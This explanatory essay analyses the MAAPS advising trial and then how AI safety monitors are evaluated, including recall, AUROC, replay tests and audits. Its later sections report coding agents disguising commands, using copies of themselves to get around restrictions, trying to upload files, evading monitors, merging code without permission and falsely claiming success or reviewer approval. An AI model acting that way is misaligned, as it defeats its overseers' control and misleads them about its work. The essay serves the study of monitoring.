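Georgia State University, a large public university in Atlanta, became well known for its advising. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) reports that the university cut the number of students per adviser from 700 to 300 and used data to find students who needed help. Ithaka S+R's *MAAPS Advising Experiment* refers to "dramatic improvements in student success" associated with the redesign of advising. As at Purdue, though, other changes could have caused some of the improvement. In 2016 Georgia State and ten other public universities, including Purdue, began a randomised trial of a more intensive version of this advising, called Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS).

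### The programme and the lottery

MAAPS advisers regularly reviewed each student's degree plan, received early alerts when a student went off course, and responded with help suited to the problem. Most advisers started with 150 students or fewer.

The universities identified about 20,000 eligible students, who came from low-income families or were the first in their family to go to university. Four weeks before the autumn term, the evaluator, the research organisation Ithaka S+R, randomly selected 10,946 of them, then assigned each one by lottery, within each university, to MAAPS or ordinary advising. Some students turned out to be ineligible, opted out or died, which left 10,037 for the analysis.

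The MAAPS group lost 5.6% of its eligible students and the control group lost 3.0%. This difference matters little. Even if the extra students lost from the MAAPS group had been 20 percentage points more likely to graduate than the rest, their absence would have lowered the group's graduation rate by only about half a point.

The two main outcomes were graduation within six years and persistence, defined as having graduated or still being enrolled at least half-time in spring 2022. Ithaka S+R used a national database, so students who transferred still counted, including 590 who graduated from another university. The lottery assigned students to groups before term began, which rules out immortal time bias.

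| | Students | Graduated, control / MAAPS | p | Persisted, control / MAAPS | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven universities | 10,037 | 70% / 70% | 0.692 | 77% / 76% | 0.113 |
| Georgia State | 964 | 61% / 68% | 0.018 | 72% / 77% | 0.122 |
| UC Riverside | 995 | 78% / 77% | 0.722 | 85% / 80% | 0.060 |

The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if MAAPS had no effect. The margin of error on graduation for all eleven universities together is roughly two points either way, so the trial makes an average gain above about two points unlikely. The other nine universities, including Purdue, had no significant result on either outcome.

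Most of the universities struggled to deliver the programme. Eight kept students' usual advisers and added a MAAPS adviser, which confused some students and annoyed some of the usual advisers. At four universities, between a third and half of MAAPS students had not met their MAAPS adviser in person after two years. Six sites lost staff, and a few had no working alert system for the first half of the programme. Ten of the eleven stopped the programme after three years, when the grant money ended.

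The full programme could therefore still work despite the null result. But ten universities got that result even with a large grant, a year of preparation and a model to copy, and another university would probably face similar difficulties.

Advisers also contacted control students. In the 2019 survey, 65% of them said an adviser had contacted them at least twice to arrange a meeting, compared with 89% of MAAPS students. MAAPS students were also more satisfied with their advising, rating it 4.1 on average, compared with 3.7 in the control group. But only about 8% of students answered the survey, and those who did had better grades than average.

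### One good result in eleven

Ithaka S+R counted a result as significant if p was below 0.10, which is more lenient than the usual 0.05. With eleven universities and two outcomes, a programme that had no effect anywhere would be expected to produce

false positives = 11 × 2 × 0.10 = 2.2

The trial found a gain at Georgia State and a loss at UC Riverside. Only Georgia State's graduation result is significant at the 0.05 threshold, where chance alone would produce about one false positive.

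The size of the gain is also less impressive given that it is the largest of eleven results. The standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves an estimate, was about three points at most sites. If MAAPS had no effect, the largest gain among eleven sites would average between four and five points. The chance that at least one site would have a graduation result as extreme as Georgia State's would be 1 − 0.982¹¹, or about 18%. About half of those results would be losses, so the chance of a gain this extreme would be about 9%.

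The loss at UC Riverside is easier to dismiss. It arises mainly because 38 control students were still enrolled without a degree in spring 2022, compared with 20 MAAPS students. Graduation rates were practically the same, and some of the missing students may have been taking a term off.

Ithaka S+R corrected its results for the number of student subgroups it examined, but not for the number of universities. Instead, it tested whether the effect at Georgia State differed from that at the other ten universities. It reported a difference of 8 points with a standard error below 1 point. If those figures are right, chance alone would almost never produce a difference that large.

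That standard error can't be right. The difference between two independent estimates is less certain than either of them, and Georgia State's own effect, based on 964 students, has a standard error of about 3 points. Combining this with roughly 1 point for the other ten gives

standard error of the difference = √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.2 points

The likely cause is that the method estimates uncertainty from how much results vary between universities. Georgia State is a single university, so there is no variation to measure and its result appears almost exact. With the larger standard error, p for the difference is about 0.01. That would still be notable if somebody had picked out Georgia State in advance, but the probability of such a difference arising by chance at one or more of eleven sites is about one in eight. The same correction makes UC Riverside's difference from the other universities unremarkable.

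The eleven graduation effects vary about as much as chance would predict. Outside Georgia State, they range from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 2. Cochran's Q, a standard measure of spread, is about 9, and chance alone would give about 10. This is consistent with the programme having the same negligible effect everywhere, but Cochran's Q is poor at detecting a single site that really is different.

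### Reasons to believe the gain

There were good reasons to expect larger gains at Georgia State before anyone saw the results. It led the project, and the programme extended what its advisers already did. It also made the MAAPS adviser a student's only adviser. One other university did the same and saw no significant gain, but it had two advisers for most of the project instead of the planned three, and its alert system arrived late.

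Georgia State was also the only university to continue after the third year. Ithaka S+R mostly describes the programme there as lasting six years, but in one passage it says the programme ended in spring 2020, which would be only a year after the others stopped. This discrepancy matters for judging whether the extra years explain the gain.

Ithaka S+R's *Four Years Later* found no effect on graduation or persistence at any of the eleven universities. At Georgia State, however, MAAPS students had earned nearly six more credits than the control group after four years, and their grade average was 0.16 points higher. This is consistent with the seven-point gain in graduation after six years, since students with more credits after four years should be more likely to have a degree after six. But both results come from the same students. If the lottery happened to put more determined students in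 the MAAPS group, that group would do better at both dates. Adjusting for admission test scores, family income and credits brought from school left the seven-point gain unchanged, though none of these measures determination.

Part of the gain may also come from students graduating sooner. After six years, about 11% of Georgia State's control group were still enrolled without a degree, compared with 9% of the MAAPS group. If all of them eventually finish, the graduation gap will shrink to between four and five points. Students who graduate sooner still benefit, since they pay for fewer terms.

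The small number of advisers is a more serious limit. Georgia State had only three MAAPS advisers at any time, and five in all, for nearly 500 students. If they happened to be unusually good, the programme's estimated effect would partly reflect their talent. If just 1% of the variation in graduation depends on which adviser a student has, the standard error rises from 3 points to 4, and p from 0.018 to about 0.08. The larger standard error is the relevant one for a university that would hire different advisers.

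Georgia State's students probably gained something, because the site was special in ways its partners knew about beforehand. The true gain is likely smaller than seven points, since the best of several noisy results is usually partly due to luck. Other universities have little reason to expect the same gain.

### Did more advice help Black students?

Almost all of Georgia State's gain was among Black students. Their graduation rate was 70% with MAAPS and 55% without it, while other students' rates were 69% and 68%. The difference between the two effects would be hard to attribute to chance if this were the only comparison. But Ithaka S+R added Black students as a subgroup only in 2021, after learning that the universities were planning a project to support them. That is a legitimate reason, but testing another subgroup also made it more likely that a difference would appear by chance.

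Black students at the other ten universities do not seem to have benefited from MAAPS. Across all eleven, Black students' graduation rate was about 3 percentage points higher with MAAPS than without it. Georgia State had a third of these students and a gain of 15 points, so the rate at the other ten must have been roughly 3 points lower with MAAPS, a difference that could be due to chance.

Ithaka S+R suggests that Black students at Georgia State may have gained more because they received more advising. Over four years, advisers logged an average of 23.3 interactions with each Black student in the programme and 21.2 with each of the other students. Among Black students, 57% had a degree-plan review every year, compared with 47% of the others.

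These differences are much too small to explain the result by themselves. If every interaction helped equally, two more would have to raise the graduation rate by 14 points, or about 7 points each. At that rate, the 21 interactions that other students had would have raised their graduation rate by more than 140 points, but it rose by one point. The extra contact could explain the gap only if something unusual happened between the 21st and 23rd interactions, or if each one helped Black students more than it helped others.

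Nobody assigned the amount of contact at random, either. Advisers may see more of struggling students. A count over four years is also open to immortal time bias, because students who stay enrolled have longer to meet an adviser. In the first year, when few had left, 94% of Black students and 96% of the others met their adviser in person. Georgia State's advisers contacted students no more often than MAAPS advisers elsewhere, so the amount of contact doesn't explain why Georgia State did better.

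A university could test whether extra contact explains Black students' larger gain by giving a random half of its MAAPS students extra meetings. If the meetings raised Black students' graduation rate more than other students', extra contact would be a plausible cause. Until then, it is just as reasonable to think that Black students had more room to improve, since their graduation rate without MAAPS was 13 points lower than other students'.

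### What the universities said in 2019

The University Innovation Alliance, the group of universities that ran the trial, gave a more hopeful account before the long-term results arrived. Its *Proactive Advising* reports that, as of autumn 2019, five campuses had positive results. The gains were in grades and credits, and were statistically significant at the three campuses that had delivered the programme most faithfully. All three had kept caseloads at 150, used early alerts and reviewed degree plans regularly.

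A year later, Ithaka S+R found significant gains in grades and credits only at Georgia State, so at least two of the three successes had disappeared. The benefits may have faded once the programme ended, or they may have been due to chance from the start. If "positive" means any gain at all, positive results at five of eleven campuses are about what we would expect if the programme had no effect.

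The lottery did not determine how well each campus delivered the program, so the account's further suggestion that faithful delivery causes success has the same weakness as comparing the high schools that carried out EWIMS well with the rest. The people judging delivery may also have known which campuses were doing well. It would be a stronger test to identify the sites with the best delivery before anyone looked at outcomes, then check whether their gains lasted.

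### What the advisers knew

If Georgia State's gain was real, it could have come from the alerts or from the advisers' own judgement. Schechtman and colleagues looked for signs of judgement in the records that MAAPS advisers there kept for the first four years. The advisers had logged 5,269 meetings, choosing from a list of 20 kinds of action for each, and had written 1,888 comments.

The advisers' comments include many things that a risk score would miss. One student had a health condition that made walking difficult, so the adviser looked for classes close together. Another had no permanent home, and a third was at university mainly because a parent had applied pressure. Advisers used what they learned in different ways. One agreed that a student who was struggling with maths should drop the course and take it in the summer. When another student wanted "a 'break' from math", the adviser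 pushed for the course anyway, because the student needed the credits.

To test for the same thing statistically, the researchers paired students whose records at entry were nearly identical and randomly swapped the advisers' actions within each pair. If the actions reflected only those records and had no effect, swapping them should not change how well they predicted grades or re-enrolment. It did for five of the 20 kinds of action, which accounted for 5,615 of the 8,385 actions. The researchers therefore estimated that two-thirds of the advisers' actions were plausibly "expertly targeted".

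That estimate is generous. It counts every action of a kind that passed the test, including recommending a schedule, which advisers did for most students. The students in each pair were alike only in what the university knew when they arrived, so an adviser who reacted to last term's poor grades, which an alert system could easily use, might appear to have special knowledge. The most common reason for asking a student to book an appointment was low engagement, often a missed appointment, which software could also record.

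Schechtman and colleagues are clear that the test cannot prove skill. By their definition, an adviser's action is skilled if the adviser chose it because of something the algorithm couldn't see, it helped the student, and it helped more because of that hidden fact. If U is 1 for students with the hidden fact and 0 for the rest, the last condition is

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | U = 1] > E[Y(1) − Y(0) | U = 0]

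where Y(1) and Y(0) are a student's outcomes with and without the action. The researchers prove that records of actions and outcomes alone can never establish all three conditions.

In an invented example, an adviser sees 100 students with identical records and gives 50 of them a new timetable. Of those 50, 40 pass the year, compared with 25 of the other 50. The adviser may have shown skill by finding out which students had a clash between work and classes and fixing it, which raised their chance of passing from 50% to 80%. Or the 50 keenest students may have asked for a new timetable, and 80% of them would have passed anyway. The records would be the same in both cases, so they can't show which explanation is right.

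Skilled help can even look harmful. Three of the five kinds of action, including warning a student about progress towards a degree, were associated with lower grades. The advisers' comments suggest that they directed these actions at students who were already in trouble. This explanation is probably right, but it depends on what advisers chose to write down.

An experiment could distinguish between these possibilities. Advisers would say what they wanted to do for each student, and a lottery would decide whether they did it straight away or a term later. A second group of advisers would do the same using only the university's records. If the first group's choices helped students more, what they knew beyond the records would be worth paying for. The same question applies to people who review an AI monitor's alerts, who may know, for example, that a user had authorised an action that looked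 suspicious.

The answer affects what a university should buy. It can extend an alert system to another thousand students cheaply, but advising them would take six or seven more advisers at 150 students each. If the advisers' judgement produced the gain, using alerts to save on staff would remove its source.

### Reviews of learning analytics

Early warning systems are part of the field of learning analytics, which uses data about students to understand and improve their learning. Researchers in the field have complained about weak evidence for years. In 2017 Rebecca Ferguson and Doug Clow, who had joined the argument over Purdue's figures, published a review calling for better evidence that such tools help students.

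Sønderlund, Hughes and Smith, in *The efficacy of learning analytics interventions in higher education*, started with 689 articles. Of these, 577 were about which facts predict success, and only 11 met the standard for a test of an intervention. Nearly all of the 11 reported some benefit. The reviewers rated two studies as strong, seven as moderate and two as weak.

The ratings are not very reassuring, because the reviewers called the evidence for Course Signals moderate and repeated that courses using it "consistently retained" about 10% to 25% more students, without mentioning the dispute. Their general checklist covered matters such as study design, confounding and dropout from the study, but it did not alert them to immortal time bias.

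One of the review's two strong studies was the four-college trial of emails modelled on Course Signals. Its headline result was higher grades, but about a quarter of the students who received help withdrew, compared with about 14% of the control group. The other, of a system called Illume, reported that students at three American institutions were 3% to 8% more likely to stay enrolled. This is the most encouraging retention result in the review, though MAAPS gives reason to ask how long such gains last.

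Dashboards that show students their own progress have produced similar evidence. *Have Learning Analytics Dashboards Lived Up to the Hype?* (Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 38 studies and found no good evidence that dashboards had raised achievement. Only nine of the studies were randomised trials, and many simply compared students who used a dashboard with students who did not. The effects on participation were larger, and several studies reported medium or large gains.

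The largest gains in that review came from small studies. Three of them, with 31, 40 and 60 participants, reported gains in learning or grades of more than two standard deviations, enough to move an average student above about 98% of the comparison group. A randomised trial with 146 participants found a gain of 0.02 standard deviations on the final exam. Small studies produce extreme results more often, and journals may be more willing to publish the impressive ones, so counting positive studies can make a weak tool look effective.

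Reviews often fail to correct for this. TASO found that most of them ignore the designs of the original studies, and Wonkhe, a British higher education website, also calls the causal evidence weak. *Applications of learning analytics in the study of academic performance* (García-García, Gómez-Núñez and Molla-Esparza, 2026) assessed 19 systematic reviews and rated the quality of every one as critically low. Most of the 19 were about predicting performance, but only three of those addressed which factors mattered.

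The rating is harsh, because a review can receive it for lacking a published plan and a list of the studies it excluded. It applies to the reviews, not to the studies they cover, some of which may be sound. But it means a university can't rely on a review's conclusion without checking the studies behind it. MAAPS is more informative about long-term effects on graduation than a count of positive studies, because it followed 10,000 randomly assigned students for six years.

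## Tests of AI monitors on prepared examples

Ithaka S+R had to wait six years to learn whether MAAPS raised graduation rates. The developer of an AI monitor can get a result far sooner by running the monitor on examples that people have already labelled as harmful or harmless. The result shows how well the monitor predicts, but usually not how much harm it prevents.

### How developers score a monitor

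The monitor gives each example a score for how harmful it looks. The developer picks a cut-off that flags a small share of harmless traffic, often 1%, and reports recall at that cut-off.

Another common measure, AUROC, doesn't depend on a cut-off. The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", and the curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off. The area under it has a simple meaning:

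AUROC = P(a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one)

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. By this measure, Wisconsin's dropout scores reached about 0.8.

A monitor can have a high AUROC and still be useless at the cut-off a developer needs. Suppose every harmful example scores higher than 92% of the harmless examples but lower than the other 8%. The AUROC is 0.92, but a cut-off that flags only 1% of the harmless examples would be above every harmful example's score, so recall would be zero.

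The false positive rate can also move away from its target when the harmless examples change. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) compared six monitors that read a model's answers, and set each cut-off to flag 5% of one set of harmless answers. On new harmless answers, a monitor called Qwen3Guard flagged 5.6%, while another flagged 19%, though its recall was slightly higher (98.6% compared with 96.8% for Qwen3Guard).

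### The added catch

Most AI models refuse many harmful requests without a monitor. An added catch is a harmful case that the monitor stops and nothing else would have.

Suppose people send a model 1,000 harmful requests, and it refuses 900 of them. A monitor flags 90% of the requests the model refuses and 30% of the 100 it answers. Its recall is

recall = (0.9 × 90%) + (0.1 × 30%) = 84%

The monitor flags 840 harmful requests, but the model would have refused 810 of those anyway. The monitor therefore stops only 30 of the 100 harmful answers the model would have given, and the other 70 reach the user. A second monitor flags 60% of the harmful requests the model would refuse and 60% of those it would answer. Its recall is only 60%, but it stops 60 harmful answers, twice as many as the first.

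More generally,

added catches = harmful requests × share answered × recall on answered requests × share of those flags that prevent the harm

The example sets the last term to 1, as if blocking always worked.

A flag on a refused request can still be useful if the developer suspends users who keep asking for harmful help, because the suspension may prevent a later request that the model would have answered. The developer would have to measure this benefit of suspending accounts separately.

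### Requests that the model would answer

In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) measured monitors' recall separately on the requests a model refuses and those it answers. The test used 647 harmful requests from three public collections, each in three wordings. Karne sent every version eight times to Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open-weight Google model, and counted a version as answered if the model complied at least once.

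Seven monitors then scored the same requests, with each cut-off set to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real conversations. Four were language models that read the request, and the other three read Gemma's internal activity as it processed it. The table gives the results for the wording that Gemma answered most often, which it did in 340 of the 647 cases.

| Monitor | AUROC | Recall, refused requests | Recall, answered requests | Ratio |
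|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 26% | 4% | 6.4 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.85 | 55% | 26% | 2.1 |
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 63% | 47% | 1.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.86 | 63% | 55% | 1.1 |
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 67% | 21% | 3.2 |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 71% | 22% | 3.2 |
| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 66% | 24% | 2.8 |

Every monitor caught refused requests more often than answered ones, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. Five of the seven had an AUROC of about 0.85 or higher, so a developer looking only at AUROC would have seen little wrong. AUROC would also have been a poor guide to which monitor to buy. The attention probe had a higher AUROC than gpt-oss-safeguard, but it caught about 75 of the 340 answered requests, compared with about 187 for gpt-oss-safeguard.

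The word "mostly" in Karne's title partly reflects how often the model refused. Gemma answered only 60 of the 647 requests in their original wording, so even a monitor with equal recall on answered and refused requests would have 91% of its catches among the refused ones. The ratio in the last column is better evidence of a weakness because it doesn't depend on how many requests the model refuses.

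Karne's data count against the possibility that the answered requests were milder, so that the model was right to answer them and the monitors were right not to flag them. Gemma answered 344 requests in one wording after refusing them in a blunter one, and for 297 of these, two automated graders agreed that at least one answer was harmful. Two people who read a sample of the answers rated nearly all of them harmful. The gap also appeared in each of eight categories of harm when Karne pooled the four language-model monitors, with ratios from 1.13 to 1.88.

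Karne's explanation is that the model and the monitors miss the same cases because they react to the same features of a request. If so, adding a second monitor should help little, as Karne found. The best single monitor let through 153 of the 344 requests. All seven together let through 184 when their combined false positive rate was held to 1%, because each then needed a stricter cut-off for flagging a request and their misses overlapped.

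### How far the result reaches

All seven monitors judged the request without seeing the answer. Judging answers is easier, since a harmful answer contains something to flag and a refusal doesn't. Karne's result is therefore a reason to check answers as well as requests, but it is weak evidence about monitors that already check both.

The main results also come from one model. Karne repeated the test of the four language-model monitors on a second model, Qwen3-32B, and the ratios for the same wording were smaller, ranging from 1.0 to 3.4. Neither model is among the strongest now in use, and a stronger one may refuse a different set of requests. All the requests were single messages in English.

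Eight attempts are also too few to show that a model always refuses. A model that answers a request one time in 20 still has a 66% chance (0.95⁸) of refusing it eight times in a row. Some catches that look redundant would therefore have stopped a persistent user.

Karne reduced the gap by retraining Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests, in all three wordings, together with harmless prompts in three wordings. On requests left out of the retraining, recall among those Gemma answered rose from 24% to 89%, with the cut-off again set at 1%. But the monitor also flagged 9.4% of innocent questions that contain a violent word, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), up from 0.4% before. A further round of changes halved that figure and left recall about the same.

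The 89% figure is probably too high for other requests, because the same program wrote the new wordings for both training and testing. On 24 sets of harmful prompts from other sources, average recall rose from 44% to 55%, a much smaller but still worthwhile gain.

### The same monitor on different models

What a monitor adds depends on what the model would have done without it, so its value can differ from model to model. Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026), in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, ran simulated conversations with three models, with and without each of several monitors. Another language model played the user, following a written plan, and the conversation continued after the monitor intervened. The table shows how many of the 132 conversations with a harmful goal contained a harmful answer, and how many of the 146 harmless conversations contained a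 needless refusal. The monitor in the table is a version of gpt-oss-safeguard that reads the user's messages and adds a warning to the model's instructions when it flags one.

| Model | Harmful answers, without / with monitor | Needless refusals, without / with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 114 / 39 | 13 / 81 |
| Qwen3-4B | 56 / 19 | 31 / 91 |
| GPT-5-mini | 19 / 8 | 18 / 78 |

The monitor prevented 58% to 66% of the harmful conversations on each model. That was 75 conversations on the weakest model but only 11 on GPT-5-mini, which already refused far more. The monitor also added 60 to 68 needless refusals on each model, with 60 on GPT-5-mini. The harmless conversations were on topics chosen to look sensitive, so needless refusals would be less common in ordinary use.

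A monitor that Guo and colleagues trained for the purpose did much better on GPT-5-mini, cutting harmful conversations from 19 to 1 and adding only four needless refusals. They note that simulated users can't capture the variety of real ones, who might give up sooner or try something no plan included.

A model's own safeguards can also weaken over time, which makes the same monitor more valuable. Guan and colleagues trained a model to refuse harmful requests, then trained it further on ordinary, harmless tasks. Before the extra training, two known attack methods succeeded 5.8% of the time, and a monitor that blocked flagged answers reduced this to 2.1%. Afterwards, the attacks succeeded 50% of the time, and the monitor reduced this to 4.2%. The number of otherwise successful attacks that the monitor stopped rose from 37 to 458 per 1,000. A developer who had tested the monitor only on the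 first version of the model might have concluded that it was hardly worth running.

### Timing an intervention in a recorded run

AI agents carry out tasks over many steps, so a monitor has to choose when to act as well as whether to act. If it stops an agent too early, it spoils legitimate work, and if it waits too long, the harm is done. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StepSafe*, trained a monitor to get the timing right, using recordings of earlier runs. They marked three steps in each harmful recording:

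- the signal, when the risk first becomes visible
- the boundary, when the agent breaks the rules
- the last preventable step, after which stopping the agent is too late

In a hypothetical example, an agent should send a sales report to a colleague. At step 3 it looks up an address outside the company, at step 5 it copies customer records into a folder where they don't belong, and at step 6 it emails them to the outside address. Step 3 is the signal, step 5 is the boundary and step 6 is the last preventable step. At each step the monitor can let the agent continue, ask a question or stop the agent, and training rewards each choice as follows.

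| Point in the run | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the signal | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| From the signal until the boundary | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| At the boundary, if a later stop would still work | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Between the boundary and the last preventable step | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| At the last preventable step | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Gu and colleagues used a simpler rule to compare finished monitors. A monitor succeeds on a harmful run if it intervenes at or before the last preventable step, and on a safe run if it never intervenes. The larger version of StepSafe failed to act in time on 21.7% of harmful runs and interrupted 25.2% of safe ones. Another monitor, ShieldAgent, failed on only 4.7% of harmful runs but interrupted 65.3% of safe ones.

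Counting late flags as failures lowers some monitors' scores considerably. Qwen3Guard flagged 43.7% of harmful runs, which is the figure ordinary recall would give, but only 24.4% in time. Its developers built it to judge text rather than an agent's actions, which may explain why it often flagged a run only once the damage was visible.

The marked steps are judgements made by an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, after it read each complete run. A second model checked its choices. A reader who knows how a run ends may see a warning in an early step that nobody could have recognised at the time. Gu and colleagues accept that the signal is subjective, so they score the finished monitors against the last preventable step, which is usually easier to identify because something irreversible happens there.

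### What a recording leaves out

A recording of an unmonitored run shows Y(0), the outcome without the intervention, but not Y(1), the outcome with it, because the agent ran without the monitor. Gu and colleagues end each replay at the monitor's first intervention and count the harm as prevented if the intervention came in time. After that intervention, a live agent might give up, return to its proper task, or reach the same harmful result another way.

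Suppose a monitor intervenes in time on 80 of 100 recordings of agents causing harm. If half of those 80 agents would have found another route that the monitor missed, it would have prevented 40 harms instead of 80. Replaying the recordings would give the same result either way. A replay also can't test whether asking a question works, since nobody answers.

*SafeMCP* (2026) argues that replaying recorded runs is an adequate test for a monitor that can only end a run, because everything up to that point would have been the same. Monitors that change what the agent does next need live tests. The argument for recordings seems right as long as the user doesn't start the task again after the monitor ends the run. If they do, the recording leaves out the new attempt, which is the part that matters.

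Many monitors let the agent try again after they block an action. In the live tests in *OSGuard* (2026), a blocked agent receives a short explanation and proposes a different action, up to a fixed number of attempts. In *MobileGrail*, Zhang, Li and Chen (2026) used a similar arrangement for agents that operate a phone. They ran one agent with and without their monitor on 110 tasks in which something on the screen might mislead it.

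| Result | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 48 | 58 |
| Attack fully succeeded | 13 | 3 |
| Attack partly succeeded | 12 | 18 |
| Task failed for other reasons | 37 | 31 |

A replay that stopped at the first block could not have shown an increase in completed tasks, because it would have counted every blocked run as over. Here, agents could return to the user's task after the monitor steered them away from an attack. With only 110 tasks, the ten extra completions could easily be due to chance, though the fall in full attacks is harder to explain that way. Partial attacks rose because an attack that the monitor interrupts midway counts as partial. Full and partial attacks together fell only from 25 to 21, so the size of the benefit depends on how much harm a partial attack does.

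### What laboratory tests do well

Unlike a school, an AI developer can start two runs from the same state and change only the monitor. The model's actions vary from run to run, so one pair of runs proves little, but the developer can repeat the comparison until the average difference is clear.

Dai and Wang (2026) did this in *AgentGuard* with written safety rules for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The rules guide the agent without blocking anything, but the same test design would suit a monitor. Each of 100 tasks contained one step meant to trip the agent up, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. The agent attempted every task three times with the rules and three times without, starting each time from a fresh copy of the same project. The 600 runs cost about 16 cents each, or less than $100 in total.

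With the rules, the agent misbehaved in 26.7% of runs, down from 69.0% without them. But in 19.3% of the runs with rules, it abandoned legitimate work that it could have finished safely, which never happened without them. Fully successful runs still rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. The three people who judged the runs could see which ones had the rules, which may have influenced them, but the 42-point drop in misbehavior is too large to dismiss for that reason.

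Close control over the examples also lets researchers identify which part of a monitor makes it effective. The trials of whole school programmes could not do this. Zhang and colleagues built 35 pairs of recorded steps in which the agent took the same action, once with the user's permission and once without. A version of their monitor that kept a record of what the user had authorised blocked the unauthorised step and allowed the authorised one in 22 pairs. Without that record, the monitor did so in seven.

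Prepared tests also make rare harms common enough to study. The agent without rules misbehaved in 207 of its 300 runs. If it had misbehaved in only 100 runs per million, Dai and Wang would have needed about two million runs to see as many failures, which would have cost more than $300,000. But their results apply to tasks designed to go wrong. Every task contained a trap, so the experiment can't show how often the rules would lead an agent to abandon ordinary work.

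## Records from AI monitors in use

Records from a monitor in daily use could show how often AI agents misbehave in ordinary work and how often the monitor interrupts them needlessly. However, developers usually look closely only at the runs the monitor flags, and their models, tasks and safeguards keep changing.

### OpenAI's monitoring system

OpenAI monitors the AI agents it runs internally for misalignment, meaning actions that an agent's user or the company would not approve of. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers, followed by a human response. Layer 0 uses activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Layer 1 is a model-based reviewer, layer 2 is an investigative agent, and layer 3 is an automated investigation.

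The probes check every token (a word or part of a word) that the model produces, and anomalies go through further automated checks, SecurityWeek reported in August 2026. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI halts the process, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). This default guards against slow reviews, but it also stops harmless work when nobody is free to check the alert.

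Layers let a developer check every run with a monitor that takes little compute and save the more demanding checks for a few runs. Suppose three layers work independently, and each passes on 90% of the harmful runs it receives and 10% of the harmless ones. A person would then see only 0.1% of the harmless runs, but also only 73% of the harmful ones (0.9³). An evaluator who tested the last layer on the runs that reached it would measure a recall of 90% and miss the harmful runs that earlier layers had dropped.

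OpenAI evaluates the system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic and red-teaming, in which people try to defeat it. Recorded incidents and simulated attacks include only harms that somebody has already noticed or imagined. An audit of real traffic can uncover others, but only if it includes runs the monitor did not flag. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that outside testers found gaps in the system's coverage.

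OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines monitoring with fixed tests and adversarial audits to judge the company's models, and discusses the limits of each method.

### What the monitor found among coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described its monitoring of coding agents inside the company. The monitor at the time was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's strongest models, which read everything an agent had seen and done, including the agent's reasoning. It covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and the more serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

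Some agents disguised commands by encoding them, called other copies of themselves to get around restrictions, or tried to upload files to the public internet. Another agent, after receiving hundreds of requests for the time, began telling its user to delete a folder of security keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attack, while one reader thought the agent was trying to make the requests stop. Reviewers who disagree like this would also disagree about whether the case counts as a confirmed harm.

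OpenAI concluded that its agents were too eager to work around restrictions in order to finish a task. It had detected no sabotage, scheming (pursuing a hidden goal) or sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). That is reassuring only to the extent that the monitor would have caught such behaviour, and what it did catch can't show that.

Less than 0.1% of the traffic was outside the monitor's coverage, and it came mainly from custom or local set-ups. The omission is probably negligible if those set-ups are like the rest. But if harm were 100 times as common there, 0.1% of the traffic would contain about 9% of all the harm.

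A list of incidents also doesn't show how often they happen. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* does give rates, because it counted cases out of a known total of 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. It found severe cases of evading a monitor in around 2% of sessions, or roughly 170, and severe cases of misrepresenting success in about as many, though some sessions may have contained both. Some agents added code to a project's main version without permission, and some falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. The rates may not apply to OpenAI's staff, who may use different agents for different tasks.

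### Verification bias

Suppose a developer's monitor flags 1,000 of 100,000 runs, and reviewers confirm that 100 of the flagged runs were harmful. If nobody reads the other 99,000, the monitor will have flagged every harmful run on record, so its recall will appear to be 100%. Checking only flagged cases distorts measured accuracy, an error called verification bias.

A random audit fixes this. The developer randomly selects 5% of the unflagged runs, 4,950 in all, and reviewers read them as carefully as they read the flagged ones. If the reviewers find two harmful runs, the developer can estimate that there are about 40 among all the unflagged runs, because each run had a one-in-20 chance of selection.

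| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | about 40 | about 98,960 | 99,000 |

The estimate of recall is then

recall = 100 ÷ (100 + 2/0.05) = 100/140 = 71%

The false positive rate is about 0.9% with or without the audit, because 40 missed runs barely change the total of nearly 100,000 harmless ones.

Two harmful runs are too few for a precise estimate. If the developer could repeat the audit many times, the average number of harmful runs found might be as low as 0.24 or as high as 7.2, using a 95% confidence interval. The monitor may therefore have missed from 5 to 145 harmful runs, which puts recall between 41% and 95%. Auditing 20% of the unflagged runs and finding eight harmful ones would narrow the range for recall to between 56% and 85%, but reviewers would have to read 19,800 runs. Even if a 5% audit found nothing, the monitor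 could still have missed up to about 60 harmful runs.

Developers can often get more from the same effort by auditing more of the runs that scored just below the cut-off. They then have to weight each discovery by how likely the audit was to include it:

estimated misses = sum of (1 ÷ chance of being audited) over the harmful runs found

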